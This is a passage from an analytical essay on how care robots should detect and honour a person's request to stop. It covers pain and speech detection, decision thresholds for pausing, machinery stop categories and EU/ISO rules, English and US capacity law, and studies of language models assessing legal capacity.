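The guideline rates its recommendation to stop as strong but the evidence behind it as low quality. There are also few figures on practice. *Is the Transverse Colon Overlooked?* records that 41 of 1,447 colonoscopies at three university hospitals, or 2.8%, ended because of the patient's discomfort. That figure leaves out patients who asked to stop and then changed their minds, or who asked and got no response. Doctors also don't always notice how much a patient is suffering. *Clinician-reported Gloucester Comfort Scale scores underestimate patient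 discomfort and pain during colonoscopy* supports this with a comparison at two Amsterdam centres. A machine's ability to read pain should therefore be judged against that of people, who also make mistakes.

### What a machine can hear

Speech is the clearest signal, but speech recognition is worst for some of the people who most need care. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on recordings of people with dysarthria, a difficulty controlling the speech muscles that can result from a stroke or Parkinson's disease. The leading systems got only 1 to 2% of words wrong for mild dysarthria, but every system got more than half wrong when it was severe. The general-purpose AI models in the test, which might have guessed unclear words from context, did no better than ordinary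 speech recognisers.

The test had only eight speakers, four with severe dysarthria, and the models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better. But the speakers wore head-mounted microphones in quiet conditions, which is an easier test than a bathroom with the shower running. Word error rate also counts all words equally, as Alsayegh and Masood point out. Missing the "don't" in "don't stop" counts as one error, the same as missing a "please".

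Dementia also makes speech recognition harder. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that Whisper, a widely used recogniser, transcribes older adults with dementia less accurately than their peers, and links the errors to features such as a quieter voice. Detecting only the word "stop" is easier than transcribing whole sentences, and a robot can learn one person's voice. Alsayegh and Masood cite earlier work in which adapting a recogniser to the speaker cut errors by about 37%. These gains matter most for software that only reminds or monitors, because the person can't refuse it by pushing away an arm.

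### What a machine can see

Pain detectors usually check the face for a lowered brow, tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose and closed eyes, which trained observers also use to score pain. *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on video of 95 older adults, 48 of whom had severe dementia. The detector would score a frame that showed pain higher than one that didn't about 78% of the time, and it did equally well for people with dementia.

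That result would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because only 12.5% of the frames showed pain. Averaged over the detector's possible settings, about 37% of its alarms were right, which is better than the 12.5% expected from random guessing but still means most were false. The detector was also tested against a human coder's score of the face, so someone who hurts without showing it would count as comfortable. When Stopyn, Moturu and colleagues (2025) tried real-time monitoring of older adults, their system worked better for women and for more intense expressions, so stoical men are probably the most likely to be missed.

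Some systems fail to detect a face more often when it shows pain. Taati and colleagues tested a commercial program, FaceReader, on AI-generated portraits. It found no face in 1.2% of the neutral portraits and 12.4% of those showing pain. Among the portraits showing pain, it missed 29.9% of Black faces and 3.6% of White faces. The portraits were frontal, whereas a person who is being washed may turn away or cover their face.

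Some systems have scored higher, but mostly on easier tests. The review *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* cites one that scored 90% at grading pain from pictures of faces. Another was right 73.2% of the time when distinguishing people feeling the strongest heat in an experiment from people feeling no pain, where guessing would give 50%. The volunteers in that dataset were healthy adults no older than 65.

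Hospitals can already use an app called PainChek, which scans the face for three seconds. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) reports results for 63 people with dementia in London. PainChek scores correlated with those of an established checklist at 0.53 when patients were resting and 0.79 after they had moved, for example from bed to chair. That is encouraging for a lifting robot, but only the face scan is automatic. A person has to score the voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Resisting care is one of the signs scored, so the scale counts a refusal as evidence of pain. This is reasonable when a nurse is deciding whether to give a painkiller, but a robot's reasoning would be circular if it used the total score to tell pain from refusal.

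Researchers also try to predict agitation in dementia. *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* describes a system that used half an hour of readings of noise, light, temperature and other conditions in the home. It reached 98.6% accuracy and caught 84.8% of episodes. These figures imply that agitation took up at most about 9% of the periods tested, so a system that never predicted any would have been right at least 91% of the time. Such a forecast could help a carer choose a calm hour for a bath, but it can't be used to tell what a person means by "stop" once the bath has begun.

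### What a machine can feel

A robot that touches people can measure how hard it is pressing and whether they are pulling away. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that pulls a jacket sleeve over a person's arm. The robot treats a force above 15 newtons as a possible snag, and at 35 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3.5 kg bag, it pauses and asks for help. With these controls off, the force reached 40 to 60 newtons and the wearer had to hit the emergency stop.

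A force reading alone is hard to interpret. It would rise if a sleeve caught on a woman's elbow, but also if she were pulling her arm out of the sleeve. The best response to a snag is to free the cloth and continue, which is the wrong response if she is pulling away. Miller and colleagues' lifting controller had a similar weakness, because it learned to respond to a push by tightening its hold.

So Rafiq and colleagues let the wearer type "pause", "slow down" or "stop the dressing", though typing is hard with one arm in a sleeve. The software maps each phrase to a different command, and these correspond fairly well to wanting a break, being in distress and having decided to end. If the wearer reports pain, the robot pauses and offers to go on more gently or to abort. That is most of the Department of Health's routine, and the offer includes the choice that Mrs Ciarlariello's doctors left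 out. The robot ends the task if the pain continues after it has slowed as far as it can. The researchers ran only three trials of this, with two healthy members of their own group. In two trials the robot ended the task at the elbow, and in one it finished the dressing.

A robot can also ask for feedback before anyone complains. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a bathing robot does this whenever its force exceeds the limit for the body part it is touching. The limits start at 70% of the force known to cause pain there, adjusted for how sensitive 98 survey respondents were about that part. The researchers tried the robot on eight people without visible mobility limitations, so its value for frail people is still unknown.

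Rafiq's team measured force and Taati's team measured pain, but neither measured refusal. A detector trained on grimaces will miss someone who calmly says she has had enough. Combining signals should help, since saying something and pulling away are stronger evidence together than either is alone, but the result will still often be uncertain.

### How sure the machine should be

Decision theory offers a simple rule for acting under this kind of doubt. Let *p* be the probability that the person is really refusing. Let *c* be the cost of stopping needlessly and *d* the cost of continuing against a real refusal. Stopping is a mistake only if the person was not refusing, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Continuing is a mistake only if they were, so its expected cost is *pd*. Stopping is better when *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

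*p* > *c* / (*c* + *d*).

If continuing against a refusal is nine times as bad as a needless stop, then *c* = 1, *d* = 9 and the threshold is 0.1, so the machine should stop whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the person means it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A consultant who carries on after a request that has an even chance of being a real refusal is therefore treating a needless stop as at least as bad as ignoring a patient. Probably few of the people who answered Ward's questionnaire would have described it that way.

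The rule changes once the machine can pause and ask. Suppose a pause does a harm of 0.1 whatever the person meant, and their answer shows what they meant. Pausing is then better than continuing when 0.1 is less than the expected harm of continuing, 9*p*, which is true when *p* is above about 0.011. It is better than ending the session when 0.1 is less than the expected harm of ending it, 1 − *p*, which is true when *p* is below 0.9. The machine should therefore pause and ask when *p* is between these two values.

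This makes weak detectors more useful than they seem. Suppose 37% of a face detector's alarms correctly identify pain, and one in five painful expressions accompanies a refusal. Ignoring refusals without pain, an alarm then means a 7% chance of refusal. That is too low to end the session under the first rule, but several times the chance needed for a pause. A spoken "stop" would surely be enough for a pause at the first request. The repetition that most of Ward's consultants wanted could instead be the signal for the machine to end the session without asking again.

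If holding the woman in mid-air does 0.5 units of harm instead of 0.1, asking is worthwhile only when *p* is between about 0.056 and 0.5. Above that range, the robot should abandon the transfer and set her down without asking. If a pause does 0.9 or more, the robot should never pause to ask. Repeated pauses also do more harm. The first pause in a wash is trivial, but by the sixth the person is cold and wet, and a detector that checks every video frame could easily cause six in a minute. The software would have to judge the face over several seconds and count each further pause as more harmful.

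### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula leaves out the harm that stopping does in these cases even when the refusal is real. If that harm is *h*, stopping has an expected harm of *ph* + (1 − *p*)*c*, and it is better than continuing only if *p*(*d* − *h*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If a designer sets *d* at 9 and *h* at 10, no value of *p* is high enough to make the robot stop. The woman could explain calmly that she knows about pressure sores and wants to go back to bed, leaving no doubt that she is refusing, and the robot would still carry her to the chair.

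This is hard paternalism, and it results from the choice of numbers. Raising *d* to 1,000 would protect her, but only until *h* was large enough to outweigh it. The formula treats her refusal as one more harm to weigh against the others, but a right to refuse means that other people may not override it merely because the total favours them. Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. With a threshold of 0.1, a machine that meets a thousand protests, each with a 5% chance of being a real refusal, will continue through all of them and override about 50 people, who gain nothing from the other 950 being spared an interruption.

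The formula is a sensible way to decide whether to pause in response to a sound or a movement. Any machine must act on some degree of certainty, and leaving out the numbers would only conceal the threshold. But once a person who has capacity has confirmed that she is refusing, the AI should no longer use the formula and should only work out how to stop safely.

Even as a guide to interpretation, the formula depends on the machine's estimate of *p*, which will be least reliable for people with severe dysarthria. If the software cannot recognise a man's words, it may assign a low probability to refusal and keep going, so he would have to protest harder than someone with clear speech to get the same response. Designers can partly correct this by having the machine treat any unrecognised speech during touch as a possible stop request, although this would cause many unnecessary pauses for someone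 who mumbles along to the radio in the bath.

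## How a machine halts safely

Cutting the power is usually a good way to stop a factory robot with nobody in reach. But a robot that is asked to stop while holding a woman in its arms has to put her down first, which takes power and a few more seconds of movement.

### Emergencies, hazards and requests

Engineers distinguish emergency stops from protective stops. A person triggers an emergency stop to avert danger, usually with a red button, while sensors trigger a protective stop, for example when someone steps into the robot's path. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014), the international safety standard for personal care robots, defines a protective stop as one that "allows an orderly cessation of motion for safeguarding purposes". A stop request differs from both because it can come when the machine is working perfectly and nobody is in danger, for example when the person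 being cared for has decided to stay in bed.

The difference is greatest when the machine is ready to move again. After a protective stop, all that matters is whether the hazard has gone. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), generally requires someone to restart a stopped machine deliberately, but it lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this creates no hazard. A robot that treated the woman's "stop" as a protective stop could therefore wait until she fell quiet and then resume the transfer without her consent, and it might still comply with the restart rule.

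*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot that stays still after any stop until an operator acknowledges it at a control panel. A care robot similarly needs to stay still after a stop request until the person, or someone authorized to decide for them, agrees to continue.

Treating a stop request as an emergency can disable functions a robot needs to halt safely. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remote-controlled robot whose hardware emergency stop cuts battery power to the motors, sensors and control computer. A lifting robot that did this in response to "stop" could not lower the woman or tell her what was happening.

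### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an electrical safety standard for machinery, classifies stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt, then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the motors powered.

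The effect of a category 0 stop depends on the brakes. The NimbRo robot's arms have mechanical brakes that hold every joint when the power goes off. Without brakes, a lifting robot's arms could give way, and a 70 cm free fall takes less than 0.4 seconds. A humanoid may also fall over when it loses power, so the designers of the industrial humanoid define its safe state as balanced standing.

A category 1 stop also ends with the power off, but without the jolt. According to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the motors in one industrial robot bring the arm to rest and the power goes off after about a second. After a category 2 stop, the motors hold the arm still and the robot can move again at once.

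Manufacturers assign these categories differently. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), which compares industrial arms, lists the UR10e's emergency stop as category 1 and the KUKA iiwa's strictest stop as category 0. A carer therefore can't tell from a red button how pressing it will affect someone the robot is holding.

The sensor manufacturer wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category* describes category 2, which leaves the power on, as unsuitable for shutting a machine down in danger. That makes sense in a factory, where a robot without power is usually harmless. But while the robot is lifting the woman, the power may be holding her up, and the robot needs it to set her down. Category 2 is therefore the best starting point for her request, provided that the robot then lowers her.

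None of the categories is enough for the man with the stiff elbow. If he says "stop" at the top of a stretch, a robot that only stops moving will hold his arm where it hurts, and locked brakes could make the arm harder to free. He needs the robot to move back until it is no longer pulling on his arm.

### A lift, phase by phase

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, point out that withdrawing a robot's authority to act while it is moving a person from bed to wheelchair may itself cause harm. They propose a graduated procedure in which the robot switches to a restricted mode, slows down, and brings the person to a supported position. It then hands over to a qualified human, or makes a controlled stop if nobody takes over in time. This is a company's untested proposal, and it doesn't specify how long each step should take because that depends on the task.

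Suppose a robot raises the woman 20 cm at 5 cm per second, carries her 2 metres at 20 cm per second, and lowers her 20 cm into the chair at 5 cm per second. The times below exclude the delay while the robot recognises her request and comes to a halt.

| Phase | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 | Nearest safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sliding under her | She lies on the bed with the arms beneath her | The same, without a jolt | The robot can withdraw its arms | The bed, where she already is |
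| Rising | Brakes hold her above the bed; without them she may drop onto it | She stops gently, then hangs in locked arms | The robot can lower her | The bed, up to 4 seconds away |
| Carrying | Brakes hold her in mid-air; without them she may fall to the floor | She stops gently, then hangs in locked arms | The robot can take her to the bed or the chair | The nearer of the two, 4 to 9 seconds away |
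| Lowering | Brakes hold her above the seat; without them she may land badly | She stops gently above the seat | The robot can finish lowering her | The chair, up to 4 seconds away |
| Arms withdrawing | She sits with the arms still around her | The same, without a jolt | The robot can withdraw once she is steady | The chair, where she already is |

After a category 0 or category 1 stop in mid-air, the robot cannot make those last few seconds of movement until someone restores the power. If she lives alone, that could take hours. Some designs may let helpers move her by hand. The NimbRo robot has a separate software stop that holds its arms in position and lets the crew move them by pressing buttons on the arms.

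The nearest safe state isn't always the right one. If the woman says "stop" after 1.5 metres, the chair is 6.5 seconds away and the bed 11.5. Five more seconds in the air seem justified to avoid putting her in a chair she has just refused, unless she is slipping or in pain. But if she is frightened of being in the air, she may want the chair because it is closer. Asking her before the lift which she prefers avoids having to ask during it.

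The robot should start slowing down before it speaks. If it says only "stopping" and keeps moving, the person will reasonably think it is ignoring them. It could say, "I've stopped the transfer. I'm taking you back to bed. You'll be down in about ten seconds." If it can't yet lower them safely, it should tell them why and whether someone is coming to help.

Clear speech also makes her less likely to struggle. Under Eide and Holt's proposal, exceeding a force limit may require an immediate category 0 stop whatever the robot is doing. If she pushes against its arms, she might exceed that limit and be left stuck in mid-air. Miller and colleagues' controller responds badly to pushing too, because it tightens its hold. It would be better for the robot to support her without squeezing harder and bring her down.

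### What the rules require

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 is still current, and ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2020. It covers robots that fetch things, assist a person's movements or carry people. It excludes medical devices, so it probably doesn't cover the elbow robot.

Its definition of a safe state is too narrow for a robot that is lifting someone. The robot is in a safe state when it "does not present an impending hazard", and a robot holding a woman above the floor with locked arms might meet that definition for a while. But she is safe only in a position where the robot can leave her without creating new danger. The definition of an operator is also awkward, because the operator is the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot, while a user may only benefit from its work. One person can be both, and anyone a robot handles should at least have the operator's power to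 stop it.

The next edition will apparently give less guidance on lifting people. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of that edition, drops the clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting people with service robots. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published the new edition by June 2026. Meanwhile, companies are bringing out humanoids meant to transfer people.

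The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, and replaces a directive from 2006. Its general requirements suit a lift better than the stop categories alone would suggest:

- A normal stop must bring the machine safely to rest, after which the power to the motors goes off.
- An operational stop may keep the power on where there is an operational reason, but the machine must monitor and maintain the stop.
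- An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may set off protective movements where necessary.
- Nothing the machine holds may fall, even if the power fails.

Together, these requirements seem to allow a robot to lower someone after an emergency stop, but they rule out dropping her. The manufacturer's instructions must also explain how to rescue people immediately and gently. A lost network connection must not create a hazard, so a lifting robot should not depend on a remote server to recognise "stop" or work out how to set someone down.

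The European Union also requires autonomous machines, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, such as through speech or gestures, and to tell operators what the machines are about to do and why. That would support the robot's announcement to the woman, although it is unclear whether she counts as an operator.

The EU's AI Act, as Eide and Holt quote it, requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, changed how such rules apply to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must now write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028.

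These rules are mainly about preventing injury. A robot could probably meet most of them with a stop button that the care staff can reach but the woman it is carrying cannot.

### Stopping without hands or a voice

People can stop some machines by letting go. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 distinguishes assistive robots that fasten to the body from those that the person holds and can release to end the assistance. The 2024 draft also has a category for wearable robots weak enough for the user to overpower. Letting go or trying to overpower the robot won't help someone lying in its arms, or someone who can barely move.

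*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a robot for people with paralysis in all four limbs. It reads electrical activity in their muscles to detect attempted hand and wrist movements. The stop button is on the robot's head, so that a researcher or caregiver can stop the robot. The robot also stops a joint that meets too much resistance. A steering error once brought the arm into contact with the user's torso, without injury. The button is a poor safeguard for someone who cannot reach it, especially when no caregiver is in the room.

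The researchers screened 23 gestures, including rest, and used five to control the robot. Reserving one of those five for "stop" would leave only four for other commands, but may be worth it. Alternatively, the robot could move only while the person keeps up a signal, so that relaxing stops it. Refusing would then take almost no effort, but a spasm could keep the signal going, and holding it for a whole wash would be tiring. During a lift, relaxing would have to make the robot return the person safely to the bed rather than stop in mid-air.

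A stop control also has to show that it has worked. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports that several people testing a feeding robot pressed its touchscreen repeatedly because the buttons gave no feedback. If the same button both stops and restarts a robot, a second anxious press could set it moving again, so pressing "stop" repeatedly should never restart it. One participant with motor impairments felt threatened when the robot's thick arm first approached her, which is a good reason to let people practise stopping it before it brings a fork to their mouth.

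Typing a command, as users of Rafiq and colleagues' dressing robot can do, takes longer than pressing a button. During the carrying phase of the lift, each second of delay takes the woman 20 cm further from the bed and adds another second to the journey back. Designers should therefore test the robot with people who have the disabilities it is meant for, and time the whole interval from the person's first attempt to signal until they are safely down, because testing only the button with healthy engineers would miss most of the delay.

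Sensitive controls produce false alarms, but these do little harm if every stop ends safely. A head switch that someone with a tremor sometimes knocks by accident is tolerable if the robot responds by easing off and asking what they want, but dangerous if each knock cuts the power.

### Dividing care into steps

In the assumed lift, the woman spends 18 seconds in the air. If positioning and withdrawing the arms take another 42 seconds, that is 30% of the task. Parking the wheelchair 50 cm from the bed instead of 2 metres cuts her time in the air to 10.5 seconds, or 20% of the task. If the robot also has to raise her only 5 cm, because the chair is level with the bed and its side panel comes off, her time in the air falls to 4.5 seconds, or about 10%. The longest time needed to reach a safe state falls from 9 seconds to just over 2.

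If she were equally likely to say "stop" at any moment, these changes would cut refusals in mid-air by about two-thirds. Real refusals probably cluster around the moment she leaves the mattress. The robot could therefore raise her 2 cm, wait, and ask whether to go on, while it can still return her to the bed in less than half a second. Courts require that stopping be feasible before they find battery, and feasibility can thus depend on where someone parked the wheelchair.

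Other care can be divided in the same way. A washing robot can rinse, dry and cover one arm before wetting the next, so that a person who refuses is never left soapy and cold. A feeding robot should withdraw the fork from the mouth before it stops. In two of Rafiq and colleagues' trials, the dressing robot ended the task at the elbow. That isn't a safe exit if the person can't take the sleeve off themselves, so the robot should be able to pull it back off. For a fall monitor, a safe exit might mean agreeing with the person beforehand on who should know when it is off.

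Smaller steps make care slower, and pausing to ask at every one would wear people down. The robot can continue past most stopping points without asking, as long as it can stop at them when someone objects.

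## Whether the person can make this decision now

Once the robot has put the woman back on her bed, she is safe, but someone still has to decide whether she stays there. She makes that decision herself if she has capacity, however bad another day in bed may be for her. If she lacks capacity, someone else decides in her best interests and may have her moved to the chair.

### The legal test

In England and Wales, the test comes from the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Someone lacks capacity for a decision if they fail at any one of four things: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating their choice. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it concerns how someone reaches a decision. The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, though a temporary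 one is enough.

The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. The woman needs to understand roughly that she could sit in the chair now and that staying in bed may give her a pressure sore. She understands enough if she can follow an explanation in simple words or pictures, and she need not remember it for long. A man with dementia can still refuse a shower at ten o'clock even if he will forget the conversation by lunchtime. He doesn't have to speak, because the Department of Health accepts a blink or a squeeze of the hand.

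Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, carers and doctors must presume that a person has capacity until someone shows otherwise. Others may not treat the person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them do so have failed. An unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity.

Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time. The same man may be unable to decide whether to sell his house but able to decide about the shower, or he may be able to decide in the morning but not in the evening. A permanent setting in a robot's software that marked him as "lacking capacity" would therefore be a mistake, even if a doctor had entered it.

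The hardest distinction to make is between a strange choice and one based on a false belief. The Department of Health contrasts patients whose values differ from the practitioner's with those who misperceive reality, such as a man who denies that his foot is gangrenous despite obvious evidence. A woman who refuses to let a robot lift her because she finds it undignified is expressing her values. If she refuses because she believes the robot is taking her to prison, she may be unable to use the information she has received.

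### Panic, pain and confusion

Temporary conditions affect different parts of the test. Sedation dulls understanding and memory and can make speech unintelligible. Delirium, a sudden state of confusion that often accompanies infection in older people, can do the same, but it comes and goes, so someone may fail the test in the morning and pass it by noon. Pain and panic more often interfere with weighing, by crowding out other considerations. None of these conditions proves incapacity. In *Re MB* (1997), which predates the Act, the English Court of Appeal held that such factors show incapacity only if they are strong enough to remove the ability to decide altogether.

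Miss MB was about 23 years old and 40 weeks pregnant, and her baby was lying feet first. Doctors put the risk to the baby at 50%, though she was in little physical danger. She wanted a caesarean and signed consent forms, but she was terrified of needles. Over several days she repeatedly agreed to the operation and then refused the anaesthetic. On the last evening she agreed to a gas mask instead of a needle and got onto the operating table, but when she saw the mask she pushed it away.

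A psychiatrist testified that away from the operating theatre the woman fully understood the caesarean and consented to it, but that in the theatre "her fear dominated all". The judges heard her appeal between eleven at night and one in the morning. They held that she was temporarily incompetent because her fear of the needle kept her from weighing anything else, and that the doctors could give the anaesthetic, using reasonable force if necessary. The next morning, after hearing the ruling, she signed another form and cooperated, so no force was needed. Her son was born healthy.

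The ruling is easier to accept because her refusal blocked something she wanted. The judges added that fear can be a rational reason to refuse an operation. A woman with capacity may refuse for irrational reasons, or for none, even if she or her baby will die.

*Re MB* gives little support for carrying on through a frightened person's protest. The staff cancelled the operation when the patient refused, and asked a court for permission to override her. Waiting overnight eventually worked, although her consent the next morning was perhaps not entirely free, since she knew the doctors could now operate without it. A woman who asks for a lift and then panics as she leaves the mattress also wants the result but is afraid of the process. But little is lost by lowering her and asking again in ten minutes.

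Judges have sometimes been too quick to conclude that pain has removed capacity. The Court of Appeal reviewed a 1996 case in which a woman in labour said she would rather die than have another caesarean. Her obstetrician thought she was fully competent. The judge had very little time and, by his own account, only "the scantiest information". He decided that a woman in labour who could speak that way about her own death could not make a valid decision about anything. The appeal judges questioned whether he had any evidence for overruling the obstetrician. He had treated her refusal as proof that she lacked capacity. Software trained to associate alarming statements with confusion would make the same mistake.

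### Dangerous refusals that stand

The High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) concerned a 43-year-old former social work manager who was paralysed from the neck down by a haemorrhage in her spinal cord. She depended on a ventilator and asked the hospital to switch it off. In April 2001 two psychiatrists found that she had capacity, and the staff agreed to give her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. Then both psychiatrists changed their reports, and the hospital cancelled the plan.

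An independent psychiatrist found in August that Ms B had capacity. The hospital accepted this but kept the ventilator running because her doctors could not bring themselves to turn it off. They offered instead to reduce its support over about three weeks, which she rejected as a slow and painful death. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, ruled that Ms B had had capacity since August and that the hospital had treated her unlawfully ever since. The judge awarded her £100 in damages, according to The Independent's *Miss B*.

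A spinal surgeon argued that Ms B could not make an informed decision until she had tried rehabilitation, which might take two years. He had known patients who wanted to die when they were first injured and were later grateful that doctors had ignored them. The judge answered that people often have to make grave decisions without experiencing the alternatives first. By the surgeon's reasoning, Ms B could not even have refused rehabilitation without trying it. Carers use a milder version of his argument when they tell someone that she will be glad once she is up. They are often right, but that doesn't affect whether she can decide.

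The High Court judge accepted the evidence of a psychiatrist who thought the doctors had wrongly started from Ms B's decision instead of her ability to make it. The judge therefore warned doctors that a refusal with grave consequences may show "a difference in values rather than an absence of competence".

Catherine Shine's doctors had much less time. She was 29 and had had asthma most of her life. In March 1990, during a severe attack, she agreed to go to a Boston emergency department on condition that she received only oxygen. Dr Jose Vega concluded that she needed a breathing tube in her windpipe. She refused, argued with the staff, and ran for the exit with her sister. A doctor and a security guard caught them, and Vega had her strapped down by all four limbs. About 45 minutes later the staff began inserting the tube. Vega testified that he never discussed its risks and benefits with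 her.

Shine's father sued, and the trial judge told the jury that patients have no right to refuse treatment in a life-threatening emergency. In *Shine v. Vega* (1999), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected that instruction and ordered a new trial. It held that a doctor may presume consent in an emergency only if the patient is incapable of giving it and the doctor has no opportunity to ask the family. The court left the new jury to decide whether Shine had capacity.

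Vega had taken her refusal, her combativeness and her attempt to escape as signs of growing confusion. Low oxygen can confuse people, but a clear-headed, frightened patient might have behaved the same way. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a jury may consider a refusal of life-saving treatment as evidence about capacity, but not as conclusive evidence. If resistance proved confusion, nobody who resisted could validly refuse treatment.

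Overriding a refusal can also damage someone's health later. Shine's family said she came to dread hospitals. During another severe attack in 1992, she did not want to go to a hospital, and she died. Her father argued that the first episode had contributed to her death, but no court had established this. Similarly, an older person whom a robot has washed by force may start refusing to let anyone wash her.

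### Whether higher stakes require more capacity

In both English cases the judges cited a principle from an earlier appeal: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Bioethicists call this a risk-related standard. James Drane proposed a version of it in the 1980s, a sliding scale on which a patient needs little understanding to accept a safe and effective treatment but a great deal to refuse it. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended the idea in *Deciding for Others* (1989), arguing that any threshold for capacity balances two mistakes, overriding people who can decide for themselves and leaving people who can't to suffer the results of their choices. The second mistake becomes worse as the potential harm increases, so the threshold should rise.

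In numbers, the argument takes the same form as the earlier rule for interpreting "stop". Let *q* be the probability that a person has capacity, *d* the cost of overriding someone who has it, and *h* the harm of following the refusal of someone who lacks it. Following the refusal has the lower expected cost when

*q* > *h* / (*h* + *d*).

If *d* is 9 and a missed wash does 1 unit of harm (*h* = 1), others should respect the refusal if there is more than a 10% chance that the person has capacity. That threshold rises to 50% if *h* is 9 and to 90% if *h* is 81.

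Critics object that a person could then be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. The man with the stiff elbow understands the same facts whether he says yes or no to another stretch. If only his "no" has to meet the higher standard, he keeps his right to decide only while he agrees with his carers. Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry because they regard consent and refusal as different decisions with different risks, and think it reasonable to require greater competence for the riskier one.

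Their reply justifies checking a dangerous refusal more carefully, but it doesn't show that the person needs greater decision-making ability. In the formula, other people must be more certain as the stakes rise. Someone refusing a ventilator has more to understand than someone refusing a wash, because the consequences include her death, but the four-part test already covers that. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* contains no sliding scale. In court, whoever alleges incapacity must show that the person more likely than not lacks capacity, whatever the stakes. Ms B's case doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because she would have passed the test under either.

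An AI caregiver can sensibly apply the principle by checking capacity more carefully when more is at risk, whether the person agrees or refuses. A confused man who says yes to a painful stretch also needs protection. The formula shares the earlier rule's defect, because a designer who sets *h* high enough can make almost any doubt about capacity enough to override someone.

### AI systems that assess capacity

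Formal capacity assessments take too long to use while a robot is holding someone. *Assessment of decisional capacity* identified 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* reports that the one most widely used in research on ageing, an interview called the MacCAT-T, takes 15 to 20 minutes and requires a trained examiner.

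Professionals also misjudge capacity. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025) reports that assessors tend to underestimate the capacity of people with Alzheimer's disease and to overestimate it when the impairment is mild. Only 4% of psychiatrists use tools such as the MacCAT-T. An accurate machine could therefore be useful, even if it only advised.

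The most direct test is *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet written summaries of 234 people whom Turkish courts had referred to one hospital. For each person, the models chose among three kinds of guardianship, a legal adviser, and no guardianship. The researchers compared the models' choices with the recommendations of a board of three medical specialists.

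Gemini 3 Pro did best, matching the board in 86.3% of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always recommended full guardianship for a mental disorder would have matched the board in 65.8% of cases.

The models did much worse with 27 people for whom the board recommended a different form of guardianship, meant for old age, disability or serious illness. They got only about 30% of these cases right and often chose full guardianship instead, partly because the summaries left out whether the person had asked for a guardian, which is a requirement for this form. Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. That error is more worrying than the opposite one because the law presumes capacity.

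The models also did not have to do the hardest part of the work, because specialists had already examined each person and written up the findings. The models chose a general legal status, whereas an AI caregiver would have to judge whether the person can make one particular decision at one moment, from whatever it could see and hear. Newer models might well score higher on the same files without being any better at making that judgment.

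Research on other psychiatric judgments is only partly encouraging. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models rated symptoms from transcripts of three simulated interviews. The best two reached 72% accuracy, higher than most of the 108 early-career clinicians, who rated full recordings. The clinicians tended to infer symptoms that were absent, while the models more often marked items as impossible to assess. An AI caregiver should likewise be willing to leave undecided whether the person can make the decision.

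*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models and 35 physicians and psychologists rated patients' functioning and decided whether they were eligible for support. In both groups, the ratings had no significant association with the decisions. A finding about capacity is supposed to follow from the person's abilities, but a model with this inconsistency could describe those abilities correctly and still reach an unfounded conclusion.

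### Noticing doubt without finding incapacity

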